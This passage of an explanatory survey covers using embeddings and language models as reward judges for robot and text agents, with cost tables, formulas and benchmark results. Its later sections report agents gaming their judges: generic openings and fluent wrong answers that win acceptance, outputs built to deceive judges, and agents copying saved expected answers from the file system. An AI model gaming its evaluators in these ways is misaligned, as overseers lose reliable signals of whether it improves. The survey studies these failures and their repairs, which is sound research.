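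Robot arm tasks proved harder to judge than poses. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's embeddings of five MetaWorld tasks clustered by camera angle rather than by task. The similarity score jumped up and down even as an expert controller moved the arm steadily towards a button. The paper's method matches hand-designed rewards, but it fine-tunes the image network on 500 pictures and splits each task into stages, so it is no longer zero-shot.

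### A million frames

Embeddings have remained in use because they are fast. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compared them with a slower route in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, writes a caption and a text encoder compares the caption with the goal. On one data-centre GPU, captioning took about 2 seconds per frame, and a direct comparison with CLIP took about 5 milliseconds. For a run of one million frames, this comes to:

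| Frames judged | Number | Through captions | Through embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1,000,000 | 23 days | 83 minutes |
| Every 25th frame | 40,000 | 22 hours | 3 minutes |
| The last of every 100 | 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 50 seconds |

The captioning could run on several GPUs in parallel, but 23 GPUs would still need a day to do what a single GPU could do in under an hour and a half using embeddings.

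The extra time did not improve accuracy. The researchers took frames from successful episodes at about 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of completion and checked whether the reward rose from each frame to the next. It rose in 12 of 18 cases with the best captions (67%) and in 13 of 18 with embeddings (72%), but a difference of one case means little. The test contained only successful episodes, so it didn't measure how often either method rewards a failure.

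The model's captions described a peg as partially inserted when it was lying on the table. When goals were worded as actions, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the captions repeated the goal even before anything had happened. When the prompt offered "No actions completed" as a fallback, the model gave every frame that caption, and accuracy fell to 0 of 18. CLIP, by contrast, had trouble with small objects. The peg is about seven pixels wide at the resolution CLIP uses.

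Zhang and colleagues did not use plain similarity to the goal. They also subtracted similarity to the first frame $o_0$ of the episode, so that a state scores higher if the scene has visibly changed:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos\big(E(o_s), E(g)\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(E(o_s), E(o_0)\big)$$

Agents learned faster with a hand-designed reward plus one based on $\Phi$ than with the hand-designed reward alone. The full formula gives a bonus for as long as $\Phi$ stays high, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

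### Two judges with the same accuracy

How useful a judge is at a given accuracy depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a robot arm has to drop a can into a bin and succeeds in ten of its first 1,000 episodes. In five others, it holds the can in front of the bin, so the can appears to be inside the bin in the camera image.

A strict judge approves five of the ten successes and nothing else. A lenient judge approves all ten successes and the five episodes with the can in front of the bin. Both make five errors in 1,000 episodes, an accuracy of 99.5%. But they reward the arm's possible habits very differently:

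| What the arm learns to do every time | True reward | Strict judge, on average | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the can into the bin | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hold the can in front of the bin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict judge, the robot earns reward only by doing the task. Learning takes longer because half of the successes go unrewarded, but the rewards it does get reinforce the right behavior. Under the lenient judge, holding the can in front of the bin earns as much reward as doing the task, and it is easier because the arm never has to aim or let go. Once the robot learns to do this, it gets the maximum reward in every episode, so no other behavior can earn more and its true success rate can stay at zero.

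False positives do this kind of damage when they cluster on a behaviour that the agent can repeat. If they fell on failures at random, the best policy would stay the same. Say the judge approves a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, whatever the details. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

which rises with $p$ as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. Random false positives can still drown out the signal when successes are rare, as the error rates in the kitchen and in MiniHack showed.

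Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the asymmetry by corrupting an accurate reward in two ways. They either removed the reward from some of the states that deserved it, or kept every correct reward and added a small reward of 0.1 at places that deserved none. The added rewards hurt the agents more than the missing ones. The researchers also showed mathematically that overestimating a state's value, unlike underestimating it, weakens the guarantee on how close the agent will come to the best policy. This worst-case result doesn't show how much harm occurs in practice.

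Researchers found many false positives in embedding-based rewards. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar embeddings, and so do the same two steps done in the right and wrong order. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents with embedding rewards scored 41% to 49% below agents rewarded for novelty, while agents with no extra reward scored 28% below them. The agents therefore performed worse with embedding rewards than with no extra reward, even though the researchers had first fine-tuned the embedding networks on expert play.

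Huang and colleagues then gave each reward only once and only above a high threshold, and reduced rewards that occurred often. With one of the two reward models, these changes tripled the score in a grid world but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. They acknowledge that their tasks were unusually long and sparse, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore.

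### What 22 models make of robot videos

By 2026, researchers were mostly asking vision-language models for a score in words or digits. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such scores are. They showed 22 models 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, each with the robot's instruction, and asked for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the correct score for every video. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. If all five correct scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

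| Model | Error on all videos | Error on natural successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (trained for the task) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B (trained for the task) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The same model's accuracy could vary widely between robots. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across the collections in the test.

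The two RoboReward models are versions of Qwen3-VL that Lee and colleagues trained on about 45,000 scored examples. Most robot videos show successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's error was 1.45 instead of 0.85.

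Training reduced the larger model's error by 0.23 overall, but by only 0.08 on the 1,000 videos where robots had succeeded or failed on their own. Part of the overall gain may therefore come from the model learning how the researchers created failures. An average error doesn't distinguish false positives from missed successes.

The scores do seem to predict how well an agent will learn. In three simulated tasks, judges with smaller errors trained better agents, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then trained a real arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that seldom succeeded:

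| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The experiment did not include GPT-5 mini, whose error was nearly as low as RoboReward 8B's, so the results don't show that a judge needs special training.

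The judge gave one score per episode. A run lasted 6,000 steps and an episode at most 70, so a run of full-length episodes would need only about 86 scores. Even a slow and expensive model could provide so few, and on a real robot most of the time goes into moving the arm.

### Better instructions from three to ten demonstrations

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using Qwen3-VL-8B to judge every step. The model often gave false positives, reporting success too early. As training went on, the rewards kept rising, but the arm never completed the task.

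Demo2Reward's remedy is to rewrite the instruction and leave the model unchanged. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A demonstration with 100 frames yields 100 clips, all starting at the beginning and each one frame longer than the last. Most of these clips end before the task is done, so a good judge should answer "0" for them.

A second copy of the model, or a larger version, receives the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new wording. If the new wording scores higher on all the clips, it replaces the old one. This happens 100 times. The score is

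$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes recognised}$$

which puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that made the judge answer "0" to everything would score 1.00, and a perfect one only 1.01. The search can easily get stuck at the useless answer, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

| Task | Successes recognised, before and after | Failures rewarded, before and after |
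|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 100% → 69% | 26% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33% → 7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Place a round nut on a peg | 1% → 15% | 5% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41% | 0% → 0% |

The square nut gives the clearest evidence that false positives matter more than missed successes. Agents trained with the new instruction did better, even though it recognised far fewer of the successful clips and only lowered the false-positive rate from 1.4% to zero. Missed successes can also make training fail, as in the last row, where the original instruction would never have rewarded the stick task.

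The improved instructions describe what success looks like. "Push a mug under a coffee machine" became a description in which the white mug is fully under the machine and a small green dot, probably the simulator's marker for the target, is visible near the spout. Another instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. The researchers acknowledge that such wordings may stop working when the camera or lighting changes. They measured the error rates on the same few demonstrations they had used to write the instructions, and these demonstrations include unfinished attempts but no real failures.

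Training an agent is the harder test. On four MetaWorld tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% and beat all the other judges. Some judges, including RoboReward, achieved no success. RoboReward had learned from videos of real robots, and it gives partial scores for incomplete tasks, which may have rewarded the agent for stopping halfway. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, ten demonstrations were enough for an agent trained with Demo2Reward to match one that received the true reward.

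In all of these training runs, the judge answered once per episode. Gumbsch and colleagues considered asking it at every step too expensive for real robots. They also made each answer about ten times as fast by showing the judge only five frames and having it write a single digit without reasoning. In their tests, this also made it more accurate.

### Combining a score with a comparison

Another way to filter out mistakes is to require two kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues, whose agent learned to move around a ring, do this with their two learned rewards. One small network scores the current image, and a second estimates the probability that one image is better than another. The second network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. Let $p^+$ be its estimate that the current image is better and $p^-$ its estimate, with the images swapped, that the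 earlier one is. Then

$$r_{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the agent receives the average of the two networks' rewards, $r = 0.5\,r_{\text{abs}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{rel}}$.

For example, estimates of 0.70 and 0.35 earn the agent a full point for progress. Estimates of 0.70 and 0.60 earn it nothing, because the network has favoured whichever image came first. Performance dropped noticeably without this check.

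Combining the two rewards did not change the final success rate on the three robot tasks, which agents solved every time with the score alone. It helped in Minecraft, where tasks are longer and the scene changes constantly. Agents milked a cow in 95% of test episodes with both rewards and 50% with the score alone, and successfully hunted a cow in 52% and 29%, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model itself at every step whether the agent had made progress. This was slower, and the agents did worse, probably because a single answer contains random errors that training the small network averages out.

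### Zero-shot judges in late 2026

Two results from the autumn of 2026 suggest that general models are catching up with specially trained judges. According to *D&A* (2026), existing methods still often report progress in failed attempts, partly because they assume that the attempt succeeded. A plain prompt to a leading model yields little more than a yes or no and misses partial progress. *D&A* instead prompts the model to describe complete success and then score the video against that description. Without any training, this method matches or beats judges fine-tuned on robot data, and its scores can train agents efficiently. Work on specialised judges also continues, for instance with *RoboJev* (2026), an open model for detecting whether a robot has succeeded.

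In *MotorMind* (2026), a general vision-language model controls a robot directly and checks its own results. Average success rose to 83.3% when GPT-6 Sol was used as the model. Most of the remaining failures came from misjudging where objects were and declaring the task complete too soon.

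## Household and shopping tasks: judging agents that are themselves language models

An agent that is itself a language model works in text, unlike a robot. It reads a description of its situation, writes an action and reads the result, so the record of an episode can go into the judge's prompt almost unchanged.

Researchers often test language-model agents in two environments. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a home, with tasks such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet and at most 50 steps per episode. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked a judge about every step in both environments, which would have taken years in NetHack.

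### The judge's share of the tokens

A language-model agent is much slower than the NetHack agents because it has to read a prompt and write out its reasoning before each action. Fan and colleagues trained an agent with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and it took only about two to five steps a second, including training time. ONI's judge was faster, at 11.5 short messages a second.

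The added cost of judging every step depends on a simple ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens the judge handles per step}}{\text{tokens the agent handles per step}}$$

In ALFWorld, the agent's prompt can contain up to 2,048 tokens and its reply up to 512, for a total of 2,560 per step. The judge reads a log of the episode, with each observation cut to 400 characters, and a question of about 140 words for each step. One request holds up to 24 questions, so a 50-step episode needs three requests. If each request contains the whole log, the judge reads roughly 32,000 tokens per episode, or 640 per step. The ratio of judge tokens to agent tokens is then 0.25. These token counts are upper limits for both models.

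Grouping the questions greatly reduces the number of tokens the judge reads. If each question were sent separately with the whole log, the judge would read about 6,100 tokens per step and the ratio would be 2.4.

The actual bill for a training run of about 480,000 steps was under $20, and judging took less than 2% of the run's time. The judge was a specialised model that returns only probabilities. AWS charges $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, so using it to read the same text would cost up to about $900, plus the cost of any written answers.

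### Scoring text with an untrained judge

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of scoring a language model's output directly, without a learned reward model. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) usually works much like Motif, with a learned reward model that stays fixed and becomes less reliable as the agent's writing changes.

In direct-RLAIF, a language model that has not been trained as a judge rates each new text from 1 to 10 during training, which removes the need for a reward model. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as both the judge and the starting point for the agent. People preferred the trained agent's summaries 74% of the time over those it wrote before reinforcement learning. With a reward model trained on the same small judge's preferences, the figure was 68%. When people compared the two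 methods directly, they chose the direct-RLAIF summary 60% of the time.

When choosing between two summaries, the small judge matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues used the small judge for direct scoring to save computation, since the judge has to run throughout training. They did not test whether a more accurate judge would have widened the lead.

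Klissarov and colleagues got the opposite result in their NetHack experiments, possibly because their agents received the single digit the judge wrote, while Lee and colleagues used more of the judge's output.

### Turning probabilities into a graded reward

Before a language model writes a word or a digit, it computes a probability for every possible one. If $P(i)$ is the probability of the score $i$, direct-RLAIF uses the weighted average

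$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

and rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge gives one summary a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8, and another summary 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both. The averages are 7.1 and 7.4, so the agent gets a slightly higher reward for the second summary and can learn from the difference.

The average also has the smallest expected squared error of any single number a judge could report, if the probabilities are right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *REAL* that it gives the highest possible correlation with the true scores. They also confirmed earlier findings that averaging improves this correlation even without extra training.

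The same method works for a yes-or-no question. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw scores that the model assigns to the two words, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Kwon and colleagues suggested this refinement to their binary rewards. It needs no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities. But a reward of 0.6 can be hard to interpret. It may mean that the agent did part of the job, or that the judge could not tell whether the agent did the job at all.

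### DM-PRM: which steps helped?

A process reward model scores the individual steps of an attempt instead of its final result. Developers usually train one on thousands of steps that people or programs have labelled. Fan and colleagues instead used an existing model, Jev 1.13, as a zero-shot judge. Jev 1.13 is a closed "decision model" that takes a batch of yes-or-no questions about a situation and returns a probability for each. They call the method DM-PRM, for decision-model process reward model.

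The judge is asked whether each step made progress towards completing the task. The ALFWorld version of the question also specifies what counts as progress, such as searching a new place or picking up an object that the task requires, and what doesn't, such as repeating an earlier step. The judge's answers matched these instructions well. On a mixture of expert and random play, picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and picking up any other object scored 0.07.

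To see what the scores do, it helps to start with the algorithm they modify. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times, here eight, and compares the attempts. If $R_i$ is the result of attempt $i$, every step in that attempt gets the advantage

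$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each step of a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.62 and each step of a failed one gets −0.54. In a successful attempt, the agent is therefore rewarded as much for opening a wrong cupboard as for finding the cup. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing about the task. This happened for 9 of the 16 tasks in the first round of ALFWorld training and 14 of 16 in WebShop.

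DM-PRM adds a separate credit for each step. Let $p_k$ be the judge's probability that step $k$ made progress, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities over all steps of the eight attempts. Then

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{i,k} = A_i + w\,c_k$$

where $w$ sets how much the judge's opinion counts. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts the credit on the same scale as GRPO's advantage. The floor of 0.1 stops tiny differences from turning into large credits when the judge scores all the steps about the same.

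Suppose $\mu$ is 0.15, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 1:

| Step | Judge's probability | Credit | Advantage if all eight attempts failed | Advantage in one of two successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the potato the task requires | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.62 |
| Look around again | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.12 |

Even when every attempt fails, the agent now learns that taking the potato was a good idea.

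In DM-PRM, a program rather than the judge checks whether the agent completed the task, and GRPO uses that result. The judge can see how the episode ended from the last line of the log, and it decides which steps deserve the credit or blame. Its scores added information beyond the outcome. In early ALFWorld training, the type of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the outcome explained 7%.

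### When searching pays better than buying

The first version of the method failed in WebShop because it discouraged purchases, which the task requires. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge gave its purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. The average over all steps was 0.20, so purchases received negative credit while searches received positive credit. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes after only three rounds of training.

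The judge's scores were probably right for most of these steps, since buying the wrong lamp is a mistake. The problem came from comparing purchases with searches. Fan and colleagues changed the formula so that $\mu$ is the average for steps of the same kind. Each purchase is now compared only with other purchases, so buying in itself is neither rewarded nor punished. They also lowered $w$ from 1 to 0.3. Because the credit is not potential-based shaping, it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and a new environment needs a check of this sort before training.

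### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Fan and colleagues added the judge's credit to GRPO and to two stronger algorithms, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GiGPO looks for moments when several attempts reached exactly the same state, and compares how they went from there. GraphGPO connects the states that the attempts visited into a graph. Both get information about single steps without a judge, but only where states recur. All the agents started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the table shows how often they succeeded after 150 rounds of training:

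| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with the judge | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with the judge | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with the judge | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

GRPO with the judge did much better than plain GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO was smaller. It beat GiGPO in new rooms by more than chance would explain, but its lead in familiar rooms was too small to rule out chance. It also learned faster, reaching 80% success in ALFWorld after 70 rounds, while GiGPO took 120 and GRPO alone never reached 80%.

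Agents trained with the judge mostly went on to places they had not yet searched, while those trained without it kept returning to the same few. This made episodes with the judge shorter, so an ALFWorld run took less time with the judge than without it.

Most of the standard WebShop test goals also appear in training, which inflates the scores in the last column. On goals not seen in training, GRPO agents succeeded 77.0% of the time with the judge and 69.2% without it, in one run each.

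A hand-written rule could not replace the judge. The rule gave 1 to every valid step that had an effect and was not a repeat, and 0 to the rest. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with the judge. The agent had learned to earn reward by looking around, examining things and checking what it was carrying, without making progress on the task.

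The judge needed no training, but the researchers had to write a separate question for each environment. They chose the WebShop wording from four candidates, using scripted episodes in which they knew the right steps. They also added a note to the WebShop log whenever a click had no effect, because the site doesn't show this. They tested the judge in two environments with one small agent.

### Judges that accept wrong answers

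DM-PRM can rely on a program to decide whether the agent succeeded. When the judge's verdict is the whole reward, false positives are as dangerous as they were with robots. A language-model agent can also write anything into the text the judge reads. Most of the evidence comes from maths questions, where researchers can check the answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The agent had begun writing only short, generic openings that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though its prompt contained the correct answer. In later tests, some strong open models accepted one such phrase 60% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark in up to 35% of cases.

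An agent can also learn to write wrong answers that look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers, and train on the resulting preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The judge can overestimate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the maximum overestimate is smaller for a more capable agent. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

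Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested separate judges that did not change during training. The reward was the graded kind, computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows the results for an agent with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Agent's accuracy, before and after |
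|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Program that checks the answer | not applicable | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

Graded rewards did not prevent the problem. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even the best of them did not make the agent more accurate. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with one slip, such as a wrong sum in the last line. A smaller agent did not clearly improve with the program's reward either, so the judge can't be the only cause in that case. The judges had at most eight billion parameters and answered without reasoning. A strong judge of late 2026 would catch a wrong sum far more often.

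### Which mistake the agent finds first

A judge's mistake is harmless if the agent never triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiplied two rates that they could measure before training: how often the agent produces a certain kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{agent produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

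Suppose the judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but that kind makes up only 1% of the agent's answers. The agent earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step from it. A second kind, which the judge accepts 60% of the time and which makes up 3% of the answers, earns the agent about 4.6, so the agent is likely to learn the second kind first.

This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs where the agent exploited the judge. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone were right in six of those runs. The agents rarely produced such answers on their own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained them on a few examples. Agents without this training did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

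Exploitation happened only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47, while six accepted answers get 0.54 each. On a hard problem, a bad answer that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded, so training strongly reinforces it. Long agent tasks are hard in the same way early in training, when most attempts fail.

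### Repairs

Using several judges helped little. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the agent had learned to write. A single judge more than three times the agent's size accepted 77%. The judges share a weakness because each one assesses whether an answer looks plausible. Similarly, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges systematically reject correct answers to some questions, agents learn to refuse those questions, and that a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

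Making the judge solve the problem first worked much better. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the agent's. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. With this judge as the source of the reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. However, the judge has to repeat the agent's work, and the method requires a question with one answer to compare.

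Zhao and colleagues trained new judges to reject empty replies. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges rejected almost all the empty replies, including phrases that were not in the training data, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on normal answers. However, these judges are not zero-shot, and the tests did not cover fluent wrong solutions. Asking a judge without this training to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

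Judges trained to reason may bring a different problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained with ordinary judges soon exploited the judges' mistakes, while agents trained with reasoning judges earned high marks from a stronger judge. They did so partly by learning to produce outputs that were very good at deceiving other judges too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes another approach, in which a second model criticises the agent's answer and the agent replies before the judge decides.

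Any repair also needs testing on new cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time with the same prompt on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Checking the result with a program

As with the key on the grid, a program can often check the result without a judge. Yang and colleagues list common examples: comparing a final answer with the known solution, running tests on code, and checking a reply's format. ALFWorld's simulator can check whether the cup is hot and in the cabinet, regardless of what the agent claims. WebShop can compare the purchase with the product, options and price limit behind the instruction.

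Programs also make mistakes, but these are often easier to find. The answer checker that Lyu and colleagues used agreed with a person on 195 of 200 answers. In the other five cases, the program rejected correct answers because they were in the wrong format. A check also has to be inaccessible to the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents with access to the file system that found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers.

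DM-PRM uses a judge to score individual steps because a program that checks only the final state can't identify which of 50 steps helped. The failed rule in ALFWorld shows how hard it is to write a program that can. The final-state check also limits the damage from the judge's errors, because an agent that gets high scores from the judge without finishing the task still gets no reward for success. In early ALFWorld training, failed episodes almost never had a higher average judge score than a typical successful episode.

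Other goals can't be checked by a program at all. WebShop can check whether an agent chose the right product because each instruction was built around a specific product. A real customer who wants a present that a friend will like has no such product in mind, and no program can confirm that a summary is clear. Lee and colleagues had to ask people which summaries were better. Having the judge solve the task first doesn't protect it here either, because two good summaries can be completely different. Researchers also discovered most of the failures in maths by comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers. Without such answers, someone has to read the agent's output to tell whether a rising reward means that the agent is improving or deceiving the judge.
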